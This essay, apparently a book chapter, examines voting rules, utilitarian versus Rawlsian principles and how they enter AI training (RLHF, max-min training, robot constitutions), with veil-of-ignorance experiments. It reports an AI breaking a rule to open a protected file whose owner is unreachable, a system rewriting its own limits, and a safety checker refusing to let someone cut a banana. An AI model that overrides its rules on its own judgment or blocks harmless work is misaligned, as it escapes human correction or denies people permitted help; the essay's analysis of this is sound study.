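Rae left out the time and effort of deciding and asked which voting rule gives a committee member the best chance of getting her way. The committee has *n* members, and a proposal passes if at least *k* of them vote for it. She doesn't know what proposals will come up, and each member is as likely to be for a proposal as against it, independently of the others. Rae's answer was a simple majority, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that no other *k* does as well.

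The reason becomes clear if one asks when her vote matters. It decides the result only when exactly *k* − 1 of the others vote yes, and then she always gets her way. Otherwise the result doesn't depend on her, and she has an even chance of liking it. Her chance of getting her way is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \Pr[\text{exactly } k-1 \text{ others vote yes}]\bigr).$$

An even split among the others is the likeliest outcome, so the chance is highest when *k* is in the middle. For a committee of five it works out like this:

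| Votes needed | Chance that a member gets her way |
|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 53% |
| 2 or 4 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 69% |

In a town of 100 the advantage is smaller. A resident gets her way 54 per cent of the time under simple majority rule and almost exactly half the time if 90 votes are needed.

This is a good argument for majority rule for a party behind the veil who has an equal chance of being anyone, as long as its assumptions hold. One assumption is that people vote independently. Rae notes that if three members of a committee of five agree among themselves how to vote, each of them gets her way 75 per cent of the time. The other two get their way only half the time, which lowers the average for all five from 69 to 65 per cent. The town's 90 are a coalition of this kind, and their interests often conflict with those of the 10, so the 10 will get their way less than half the time.

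The other assumption is that everyone cares equally about every issue. Rae says he sets aside the problem of intensity because he finds it intractable. The theorem is based on how often a person gets her way, so losing a vote on parking charges counts the same as losing one on whether she may practise her religion.

*Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* describes how a utilitarian planner would choose between two candidates, by multiplying the share of people on each side by the average amount they stand to gain. Harsanyi's observer weighed the town's minority in the same way. With equal stakes, a change raises the average if more than half the people support it, which is majority rule. If opponents lose 3 points for every point supporters gain, the threshold is 75 per cent, so the town's 90 supporters are enough. If opponents lose 15, the threshold is 94 per cent and 90 supporters are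 too few, but a simple majority vote would still pass the change and leave the town 60 points worse off. The threshold approaches unanimity as the opponents' losses grow. A rule requiring the consent of everyone a decision could ruin is very close to a right.

Schmitz and Tröger study what to do when nobody can say beforehand which issues will matter most to a minority. They find that among methods nobody can manipulate, the best is always some version of majority rule, though it may choose at random when the majority is narrow. Suppose five people split three to two and those in the minority care twice as much. If the majority wins, the three gain 3 units in total and the two lose 4, so tossing a coin is better on average. If the split is four to one, the majority should win, because the four gain 4 units and the one loses 2.

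Parties who write an AI's operating rule usually know from history that some decisions, such as arrests, evictions and limits on worship, can do far more harm to the losers than good to the winners. They can exclude those decisions in advance from majority voting and from sums of utility, and use those methods for the rest.

### Rules as cheap substitutes for agreement

Contractualists think a decision is justified if the people it affects would agree to it. Asking them is slow and often impossible. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system should approximate the agreement people would reach, and spend more effort on this only when it is worthwhile. The system could consult the people, simulate a negotiation between them, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule that records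 what people agreed to earlier. Following a rule takes the least effort, and rules work well in the ordinary cases people made them for.

In the formal version, the benefit of an arrangement *x* is the product of everyone's gains compared with having no agreement. The system should choose the method *m* that gives the highest value of

$$E\Bigl[\prod_{i} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Bigr],$$

where Δ*u<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s gain, *x<sub>m</sub>* is the arrangement that the method leads to, and *C* is the cost of using it. A slow method is worth using only if the better information it provides raises the expected product by more than the extra cost.

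Harsanyi would add the gains instead of multiplying them, and the choice matters in the town. If everybody would score 30 without any system, aggregation leaves the minority 20 points worse off than that, so they would never agree to it. Of the other two rules, aggregation with a floor has the higher product, because the majority's much larger gain outweighs the minority's smaller one. Levine and colleagues say that much of their approach would still hold under a different standard, including a simple total, so a utilitarian can use stored rules without the product.

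They tested the idea with language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the 120 easy ones, following the usual rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, everyone would benefit if the agent broke a rule. For example, the agent might need a protected file whose owner, a research collaborator, cannot be reached.

Models told to follow rules used little computation and got nearly all the easy cases right, but did badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost perfect on both and used the most computation. Models told to decide first which method to use for each case came in between, and the smallest model tested, o4-mini, benefited most from this instruction.

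The experiment shows that models can switch methods when told to, but it is weak evidence about when an AI should break a rule. The researchers labelled the cases themselves and counted as correct the answer an ideal negotiation would reach, which favours the models that simulated one. Breaking the rule was also right in every hard case, so these cases could not reveal the greater danger in practice, which is a system that wrongly concludes the owner of the file would have agreed.

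Another of their examples avoids that danger. A town forbids noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours of a New Year's Eve party have been invited and want it to go on. An AI system that knew this could allow the party. It wouldn't need to guess whether the neighbours consent, because they actually have, and they are the people the rule protects.

### When the consequences change

Some utilitarians accept rules for the sake of their results, but others object that a rule should then give way whenever breaking it would do more good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* calls this disagreement perhaps the most important dividing line among utilitarians. The objection is especially strong for AI, since a system may know more about a case than the people who wrote its rules.

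R. M. Hare, in *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism*, replies by separating two levels of thinking. At one level, people follow simple, general principles. At the other, someone clear-headed and fully informed works out what is best in specific cases and uses that reasoning to choose the principles. Hare calls a perfect thinker at this second level an archangel. Ordinary people are ignorant, hurried and biased towards themselves, so they will usually be right more often by following good principles than by calculating. Hare accepts that they will sometimes do the wrong thing as a result, because a principle with enough clauses to cover every strange case would lead people to act wrongly in a larger number of ordinary cases.

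This argument weakens as a system comes closer to being an archangel, and Hare says the same about people. But the system has to come very close before it should judge case by case, because real exceptions are rare. Suppose breaking a rule is right in 100 cases out of 100,000, and a system recognises 99 of these but mistakes 1% of the other cases for exceptions. It will break the rule correctly 99 times and wrongly 999 times. If a justified breach gains 50 points and an unjustified one loses 10, the system gains 4,950 points and loses 9,990, so it would do better never to break the rule. People who want something from the system will make this worse by inventing emergencies.

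The utilitarian can still insist that rules change when the facts do, but those changes should be made by amendment. The system follows the existing rule in the case before it, and people revise the rule publicly and in advance for future cases. Similarly, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), which compares judges with AI models, recounts that precedent obliges judges to follow some decisions they disagree with, yet the law still changes over time.

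Some rules can be harder to amend than others, as in Ghoroghi's proposal for buildings. In the town, changing the ban on searches without consent might require the agreement of most of the minority as well as most of the majority, while the system could adjust its traffic rules every week. Levine and colleagues would let a system write a new rule when circumstances change, based on what it works out people would agree to. That suits traffic better than searches, because a system that can rewrite its own limits by simulating people's agreement is not firmly bound by them.

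Harsanyi's method for emergencies that can't wait for an amendment is to write the exceptions into the rule beforehand and ask how people would behave if they knew about them. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to act, both set a few firm limits and leave most other decisions to judgment.

Protections based on these grounds depend on the facts in a way that Rawls's liberties were not meant to. If the majority's claims were honest and the system's estimates accurate, the town's 15 decisions would again raise the average, and a party who maximised the average would again want to override the 10. Better measurement would not remove every reason for fixed principles, however. The system that deterred the woman from opening a bakery had exact figures for what her premises were worth to everybody.

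## How each rule is built into an AI system

After a town chooses an operating rule, it still has to make the AI system follow it. For a language model, this usually means training on people's ratings, which combines their preferences in a particular way even if nobody chose to aggregate them.

### Training on comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading AI labs use, according to Caputo. It has three steps:

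1. Developers train a language model on good examples of the task.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developers use their choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score.
3. The developers train the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Someone for whom two answers are worth *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> picks the first with probability

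$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

so she chooses almost consistently when the gap is wide and almost at random when it is narrow. There are many raters but only one reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work out what it learns from them. If group *u* supplies a share η<sub>*u*</sub> of the ratings and picks the first answer with probability *p<sub>u</sub>*, the best-fitting model predicts the first answer with probability Σ η<sub>*u*</sub>*p<sub>u</sub>*.

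This averages choices, whereas Harsanyi averaged utilities, and the two averages can rank answers differently. Suppose the town's system has two possible answers to a question about policing. Each of the 90 majority members prefers answer A by 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and each of the 10 minority members prefers answer B by 5. B has the higher average utility, because 0.1 × 5 is more than 0.9 × 0.4. But majority members pick A 60 per cent of the time and minority members pick it less than 1 per cent of the time, so A wins 54 per cent of all comparisons and gets the higher score. Making the minority's preference ten times as strong would hardly change the result, since they already pick B nearly every time.

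The weights depend on who happened to give the ratings. If the minority supplied 20 per cent of the ratings instead of 10, B would win 52 per cent of the comparisons. A person who rates twice as many answers gets twice the weight.

The result also depends on which answers raters compare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this kind of training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is in effect how often an answer would beat a randomly chosen rival. Suppose 60 residents rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. If raters compare only A and B, A wins 60 per cent of the time. If they compare all three, A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, but B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent. B then scores higher than A, although nobody's preference between the two has changed.

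The size of the penalty in the third step, β, also affects how often the model gives each answer. Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to give A or B in the policing example. The reward model scores A higher by 0.16, so the optimally trained model gives A with odds of *e*<sup>0.16/β</sup> to 1. At β = 1 it gives A 54 per cent of the time, the same rate at which the raters chose A. At β = 0.1 it gives A 83 per cent of the time. An engineer might choose β to keep the answers fluent, but the choice also determines how often the minority gets the answer it wants.

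Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyse a system that gives answers with the same probabilities as the fitted model. Its effect on everyone's welfare is the same as if it picked a random rater for each question and gave the answer she would choose. The proof assumes that the system meets the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. The system is therefore closer to a lottery among raters than to a sum of utilities. It also rewards exaggeration, since a rater gains influence by choosing more consistently than her real preferences would lead her to.

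Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure the resulting loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case. They prove a lower bound on distortion for any method that gives everyone the same mix of answers and learns from one comparison per person. If people pick an ideal answer over a worthless one 73 per cent of the time, no such method can guarantee a distortion below 1.08. At 98 per cent the bound is 2.07, and at near certainty it passes 5. The bound rises as raters become more consistent because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

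Some newer methods are designed to recover what pooling loses. *MixDPO* (2026) drops the usual assumption that all comparisons matter equally and learns a range of preference strengths from the data. It preserves subgroup preferences better and achieves competitive overall results. Wang and Peters (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, examine a training method that favours the dominant group because it grades each answer against others produced at the same time, as if all users were interchangeable. Grading each answer against the past rewards of users with similar preferences led to faster learning and higher rewards.

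### Training for the group served worst

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an alternative based on maximin. Let *F<sub>r</sub>*(π) be the average score that reward model *r* gives to the answers of language model π, and let *D* measure how far π has moved from the starting model. Ordinary training uses one reward model fitted to everybody's ratings:

$$\max_{\pi}\; F_{r}(\pi) - \beta D(\pi).$$

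Max-min training fits a reward model *r<sub>u</sub>* to each group and raises the lowest score:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; F_{r_u}(\pi) - \beta D(\pi).$$

The developers don't need to know the groups in advance. They start with several reward models, assign each rater to the one that best predicts her choices, refit each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeat. They then train the language model in rounds, each time towards the preferences of whichever group currently scores lowest.

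In a small test, 80 per cent of the ratings favoured film reviews with a positive tone and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. A larger test used an open model, Tulu2-7B, and three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's, judged by each group's preferences.

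| Pair | Max-min training | Pooled ratings, equal groups | Pooled ratings, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

(The second figure in each cell is for the group that was the minority in the ten-to-one ratings.)

Compared with ten-to-one pooling, max-min training improved the minority's result by 10 to 15 percentage points and the majority's slightly. In a few comparisons with two-to-one or six-to-one pooling, the majority lost up to about one point. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results, and the test had only 50 prompts. The method also learned its groups from an even mix of users, so it is fairer to compare it with pooled ratings from equal groups.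 In that comparison, the gains for the group that had been the minority shrink to 8, 2 and 3 points.

Max-min training also has a theoretical weakness. Bradley–Terry choices depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves the predicted choices unchanged but could stop that group from counting as the worst off. A developer who decides where each group's scale begins is therefore deciding which group counts as worst off. The method also protects groups rather than individuals, and a group's average can hide a member who fares very badly.

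The two kinds of training are also more similar than they look. The lowest of several scores equals their weighted average under the least favourable weights, and *MPO* (2025) uses this relation to show that max-min training generalises averaging with fixed weights. In the town, putting enough weight on the minority leads to fixed principles, as maximin does, so someone who saw only the finished system could not tell which argument had led to it.

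Later work still trains for the worst case, but over a different set of cases. *Which Preferences to Train On* (2026) considers a single model that can adapt to different weightings of several goals, and proves that training for average performance can ignore weightings that are hard to serve. If these come up in 1 per cent of the training, failing at them completely lowers the average by at most 1 per cent. To prevent this, the paper proposes letting an adversary choose the weightings to train on.

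Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, aim to protect every group, not only the worst-served one, because a group slightly above the minimum may also be doing much worse than it could. Their algorithm compares how well each group does with the best that any single mix of answers could do for that group, even when groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion (lower is better) was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

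The coffee test works because the system may recommend a different coffee to each person. If two equally common kinds of user each like only one of two answers, a system that treats them alike satisfies at most half of them, but one that can tell them apart satisfies everyone, leaving no conflict for an operating rule to settle. Tailoring the output to each person can't remove the conflict when a self-driving car must hit one of two people or a policing system must decide which streets to patrol.

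### Adding up within limits

Aggregation with a floor requires finding the highest total that leaves nobody below a limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this for systems that choose between two options at a time. They describe each person by the weights she gives to features of the options, as in the voting-based car. They describe each system by its impact, or how its choices differ on average from those of a coin toss. For example, a kidney-allocation system might pick patients who have waited half a year longer on average than those picked by a coin toss, and who stand to gain two fewer years of life. Someone who values a year of waiting at 8 and a year of life at 1 scores this impact at 8 × 0.5 − 2 = 2. Someone who values both at 1 scores it at −1.5, so she would prefer the coin toss.

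Any blend of two achievable impacts is also achievable, and each person's score rises in proportion to the features she likes. Finding the highest total that meets a list of floors is therefore a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to convert the solution into settings for a single model. They cite Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to justify maximising a weighted sum.

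In the solution, the floors work like extra votes. It is the system that maximises

$$\sum_{n} (w_n + \eta_n)\,u_n,$$

where *w<sub>n</sub>* is person *n*'s ordinary weight and η<sub>*n*</sub> is an extra weight, which is zero for anybody who would be above the floor anyway.

The town illustrates this if its system can use different rules for different decisions and the scores blend in proportion. For a minimum score of 30, the system should use aggregation for a third of its decisions and the middle rule, which gives the minority 40, for the rest. The average is then 71.4. This blend is among the best choices for a designer who counts each minority member 1.8 times. As the floor rises, each further increase lowers the average by more. The town's scores already showed this, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove it in general. Setting the floor at the highest level that everyone can reach leads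 to maximin.

They tried the method on people's choices in four areas: which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should receive donated food, which of two language-model answers is better, and, using Moral Machine data, whom a self-driving car should spare.

| Decision | Comparisons per person | New choices predicted correctly | Welfare lost if a random respondent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
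| Kidneys | 480 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Model answers | 57 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Car accidents | 69 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The last column shows the loss compared with the highest possible total. Pooled training would lose roughly the same amount if everyone chose with perfect consistency and gave the same number of ratings. The loss was smallest where people agreed most.

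The data on model answers came from 2,387 people. Pooled training, following a random respondent's choices, and even the system with the highest total each left some of them worse off than a coin toss would. With floors, nobody fell below the limit, but the average was lower, and it dropped further as the limit tightened. Wojtowicz and colleagues plot this loss but don't give a figure for it. Most of the loss came from a few people with unusual preferences. Removing one of them from the data would make everyone else better off, and a guarantee is meant to resist that kind of pressure.

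A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as the estimate of what each person wants. For car accidents, the fitted preferences predicted a person's other choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A floor based on such estimates might protect someone from outcomes she doesn't mind.

These floors also differ from the ones that parties behind a veil would want, because they protect the people who compared kidney patients, not the patients. A respondent falls below her floor when the system decides against her opinion too often, but a patient could die without anyone falling below a floor. To protect the positions that a party might occupy, a designer would have to measure how the system's decisions affect the people it decides about. The mathematics would allow this, but the surveys collected respondents' opinions instead.

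### Maximin for a car

The philosopher Derek Leben turned maximin into an operating rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). A car that cannot avoid endangering someone estimates each person's chance of survival under every available action. It then takes the action whose lowest chance of survival is highest. Leben argues that self-interested people in a fair bargaining position would agree to this. A writer on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) thought the proposal sounded "eminently feasible". In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben extends the same principle to machines such as search and rescue drones.

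The rule has a clear advantage in the town. It uses only chances of survival, so neither ethnicity nor the prejudices of the 90 can affect the calculation.

In Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosopher Geoff Keeling rejects Leben's answer. An invented crash shows one reason to do so. These are the chances of survival:

| | Drive straight on | Swerve |
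|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 10% | 100% |
| Five people at a bus stop | 100% each | 11% each |

The lowest chance of survival is 10 per cent if the car drives on and 11 per cent if it swerves, so under maximin it swerves. Swerving raises the expected number of deaths from 0.9 to 4.45. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people would face a 15 per cent chance of death if the car drove on and 74 per cent if it swerved, so it is hard to see why self-interest would lead her to accept the rule. The calculation uses survival probabilities but leaves out the equally simple fact that there are five people at the bus stop.

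Leben could reply that each person is owed a separate justification, and that the pedestrian would have a slightly stronger complaint than any of the five. But their complaints differ by one percentage point, which is probably smaller than the error in the car's estimates. Rawls's conditions for using maximin don't hold here either, because the car can estimate the odds and the cautious option leaves five people with an 11 per cent chance of survival.

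Survival is also too narrow a measure. A car would choose a 99 per cent chance of survival with certain paralysis over a 98 per cent chance with full recovery. And if a cyclist with a helmet is more likely to survive a collision than one without, the car will hit the cyclist with the helmet. A cyclist who knew this would have a reason to leave her helmet at home, which is the sort of incentive effect Harsanyi wanted people to count when comparing rules. A broader measure of harm would account for the paralysis, but the car would still hit the cyclist with the helmet.

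Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that attention to trolley dilemmas distracts from choices about how autonomous vehicles learn, which matter far more morally. A town that adopted Leben's rule would still depend on a learned program to estimate each person's chances of survival.

### Rules written in words

Fixed principles seem easier to build because a developer can write them down, but training turns even absolute principles into scores. Constitutional AI keeps the second and third steps of RLHF but has a model judge answers by written principles, replacing many of the human comparisons. If the town trains its system never to consider ethnicity, a breach lowers an answer's score by some amount. The rule then works as a heavy weight in a sum rather than as a right, and an answer with enough other merits may still score higher.

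A developer can instead give the system the text each time it decides. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested 339 robot constitutions this way at Google DeepMind. A model read a situation, an instruction and a constitution, and judged whether the instruction violated the constitution. The researchers compared its verdicts with human judgments of which instructions were undesirable. They then repeated the test after telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but to obey the constitution strictly.

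| Constitution | Agreement with people | Agreement with good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| "Good person", two lines, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| "Best for humanity", one line, amended ten times | 86.2% | 65.4% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

(Without a constitution, the model had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question.)

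The short, general instructions did as well as the long list when the model's own values were sound, but much worse when those values were reversed, because they left nearly everything to the values. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" means the same thing whether the model's values are good or bad. But the 128 rules run to about 300,000 characters. A list of 32 rules with 12,545 characters did nearly as well, with 85.8 and 78.9 per cent.

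Sermanet and colleagues also warn that instructions to maximise the benefit to humanity might score well and still cause needless harm to individuals. Their benchmark cannot measure this danger because it takes human votes as the right answers, and a rule that served most people at the expense of a few could agree with nearly all the votes. Testing fixed principles against these votes makes the majority's preferences the standard again.

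Amendment can also turn a fixed principle into one that adds up harms across people. The researchers had a model invent cases in which a rule gives a bad result and then revise the rule to cover them. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery. In one example, the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. That makes sense for surgery, where the patient bears the harm and gets the benefit, but the same wording would allow a robot to injure one person to spare two. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the agreement scores of the Three Laws to 81.5 and 54.0 per cent, but raised the scores of several longer lists.

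A prohibition is harder to override when a separate program enforces it. Sermanet and colleagues proposed a "safety brain" that checks the main system's instructions before the robot acts, and tested it on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already taken over the main model. With some constitutions, the checker caught every dangerous instruction. No score could outweigh its veto, but it still had to interpret the constitution's wording. In a live trial, one checker refused to let a person cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

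## What people and language models choose behind a veil

Several research teams have put people, and more recently language models, into situations like the ones Harsanyi and Rawls imagined. The results seem to conflict. Students have agreed on a guaranteed minimum income, people choosing a rule for an AI assistant have preferred to help the worst-off, and people imagining a car crash have wanted the car to save the larger number of people. Most of these differences come from the options the researchers offered, what they revealed about the odds, and how much people stood to lose from a bad draw.

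### Students choosing how to share income

In *Choosing Justice* (1992), the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer reported an experiment with 34 groups of five university students from the United States, Canada and Poland. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, describe its design in detail because they repeated it with language models. The students considered four principles for distributing income:

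- the highest possible income for the worst-off person
- the highest average income
- the highest average income that leaves nobody below a floor
- the highest average income that keeps inequality below a limit

The students first worked alone. They ranked the principles, then saw four income distributions and learned which one each principle would select. Every distribution had five income classes, and the researchers told the students the chances of landing in them were 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 per cent. After a test of understanding and a second ranking, each student played four rounds for money. In each round she picked a principle, a random draw assigned her an income class, and she received $1 for every $10,000 of income. She also saw what she would have earned under the other principles. The odds in these rounds were fixed, but the students didn't know them exactly.

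The five students then had to agree on one principle for the whole group, with higher stakes and without having seen the incomes that would determine their pay. They talked for at least five minutes and confirmed any agreement by secret ballot. If they failed to agree, a random draw set their pay.

Of the 34 groups, 23 agreed on the highest average with a floor, two chose the limit on inequality, one chose the highest minimum, one chose the plain average, and seven reached no agreement. Taken literally, Harsanyi's and Rawls's predictions were each correct for one group.

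Moderate caution would explain this result, since a party in the town with a risk aversion from about 0.5 to 4.2 also chooses the floor. The need for unanimity may have helped too, because the floor is an easy compromise. The 23 agreements therefore don't mean that the floor was the first choice of all 115 students.

The principle also leaves open how high the floor should be. In the town, "the highest average with a floor" can support any of the three operating rules, depending on the floor. A floor of 10 points or less allows aggregation, one between 10 and 40 requires the middle rule, and one between 40 and 55 requires fixed principles. Two groups that both voted for a floor could therefore disagree about what the town's AI should do.

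### An AI assistant that helps the worst-off or the whole group

The experiment closest to choosing an AI's operating rule is *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. They recruited 2,508 people for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense. An AI assistant would add to some players' harvests, and the participant chose the rule it would follow.

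Under one rule, the assistant helped the players most disadvantaged at the start. Under the other, it collected as many trees as possible by working on the denser fields, which helped players already ahead. Some participants learned which field was theirs before choosing a rule, and others only afterwards. Participants were told that they would earn a bonus of up to £1.50 depending on their harvest, but the researchers paid everyone the maximum.

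The computer allotted the fields at random, so a player behind the veil could expect a quarter of the group's total harvest. A player who cared only about her expected bonus should have told the assistant to collect as many trees as possible. Most people behind the veil told it to help the worst-off instead.

Weidinger and colleagues report the effect of the veil as an odds ratio: the odds that someone behind the veil chose the rule favouring the worst-off, divided by the odds for someone who knew their field. The table's last column converts the ratios to percentages, assuming that 40 per cent of those who knew their field chose that rule.

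| Study | Recruits | Version | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Share behind the veil, if 40% without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 86% |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 63% |
| 3 | 891 | Playable game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 59% |
| 4 | 253 | Other players openly bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | 75% |
| 5 | 235 | Rules called "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect | |

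The two large studies give the most reliable estimates of the effect, a little over 2. The first study's estimate of 9.3 is probably too high.

In the fifth study, people saw the same bar charts of who would get what but no description of the rules in words, and the veil made no significant difference. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need words to reason about principles. But the wording itself may have influenced people's choices, since "most disadvantaged" evokes more sympathy than "Principle A". The fifth study was also small and could easily have missed a real effect, because the fourth, which was about the same size, found one that only just reached statistical significance.

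### After the veil lifts

Rawls wanted to know whether people could keep to a principle once they knew their place. Weidinger and colleagues tested something similar. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new field at random, told her which it was, and asked which rule she would choose for another round. The interesting cases were the participants whose first choice of rule had helped them but would leave them without help in the new field.

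In the second study, 66 per cent of the people who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst-off made the same choice again, even though the rule of collecting the most trees would now have benefited them more. Among those who had known their field the first time, 30 per cent did so. Of the people who had chosen the tree-collecting rule from behind the veil, only 29 per cent kept to it when they were given a poor field, about the same as the 33 per cent among people who had known their field.

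This is weak evidence for Rawls's claim that people find it hard to accept a loss for the sake of a larger total. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping to a principle. The comparison with people who knew their field is also a little unfair, because it includes only those who had first picked the rule that favoured them. Many of them presumably picked it for that reason, so they had reason to drop it when their position changed. In the studies with bots and with neutral labels, the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept to their choice.

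### Fairness or fear

A person might help the worst-off because she thinks it fair, or because she is afraid of being one of them. Weidinger and colleagues asked people to explain their choices and measured their attitudes to risk with a questionnaire. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a standard measure of fit, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk and 2.5 per cent or less for political views. A typical participant wrote that, because she didn't know which field would be hers, "I might as well make it more fair for everyone".

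The gap is probably smaller than it looks. People gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who has just told an assistant to help the most disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. The 51.2 per cent may therefore partly reflect the choice itself. Also, a general questionnaire about risk only roughly predicts how someone will treat a particular gamble.

Participants in the fourth study knew that the other players were bots, so there was nobody to be fair to, but they still preferred to help the worst-off more often behind the veil. Perhaps they were protecting themselves, or perhaps the game triggered a habit of fairness. In the fifth study, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often but did not choose differently.

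Weidinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch that better separates fear for oneself from concern for others. People behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. Fear for oneself would be the same in both cases, so concern for others must explain at least part of the difference.

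### Saving the larger number

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 people, and the results seem to favour Harsanyi. Participants first imagined they might be any of the people affected by a dilemma and said what they would want for themselves. They then considered the ordinary version of the dilemma and said what was morally right. A control group gave only the second answer.

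In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Few people normally approve of pushing him. Behind the veil, a participant has an equal chance of being any of the six, so her chance of surviving is five in six if someone pushes him and one in six if no one does. People who had reasoned this way were afterwards more likely to approve of pushing him.

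A study with real money had a similar result. Participants decided whether $200 should go to an American charity or an Indian one. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) reports that those behind the veil had a one in three chance of being an American who would benefit and a two in three chance of being an Indian who would. They were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

In the self-driving car dilemma, the car can either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Someone equally likely to be any of the ten people has a 90 per cent chance of living if the car swerves and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. After considering those odds, people were more willing to say that cars should minimise deaths.

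The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining oneself as someone else, and either might have changed people's minds even without impartiality. To check this, Huang and colleagues ran a study with 735 people in which the control group did the same exercise with the odds reversed, giving them a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) reports that the people with impartial odds still gave more utilitarian answers. However, the reversed odds make staying on course the selfish choice, so they may have pushed the control group away from utilitarian answers and widened the gap. Huang, Greene and Bazerman say that anchoring on an earlier answer cannot explain their results overall.

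### What the stated odds do

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that stating the odds turns a case of ambiguity into one of ordinary risk. They also object to the instruction to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective". Swerving was safer for the participant and also saved more lives, so they argue that a selfish wish for safety could have produced the result.

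The objection about ambiguity is right if the experiment is supposed to represent Rawls's veil, where the parties don't know the odds, but not if it represents Harsanyi's, which assumes equal odds. The complaint about caution is less convincing, because anyone who wants to live, even someone who loves gambling, prefers a 90 per cent chance of living to a 10 per cent chance. Attitudes to risk therefore don't change the selfish answer.

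The car dilemma cannot test Harsanyi's rule against Rawls's. The worst outcome is death whichever way the car goes, so maximin favors neither option. The experiment does show that people become more willing to choose based on the number of lives saved after they have thought impartially.

Martin and colleagues prefer to give people an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. The participant's own chance of dying is then one half whatever the car does, so she has no selfish reason to choose either option. People still favoured the car that saved more lives, and they were more willing to buy one. This is better evidence that they cared about the number of deaths for its own sake. But the design doesn't restore ambiguity, since one half is also a known probability. It also gives equal chances to the two positions instead of the people in them. Weithman found the same discrepancy between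 Harsanyi's own versions of the equal-chance assumption.

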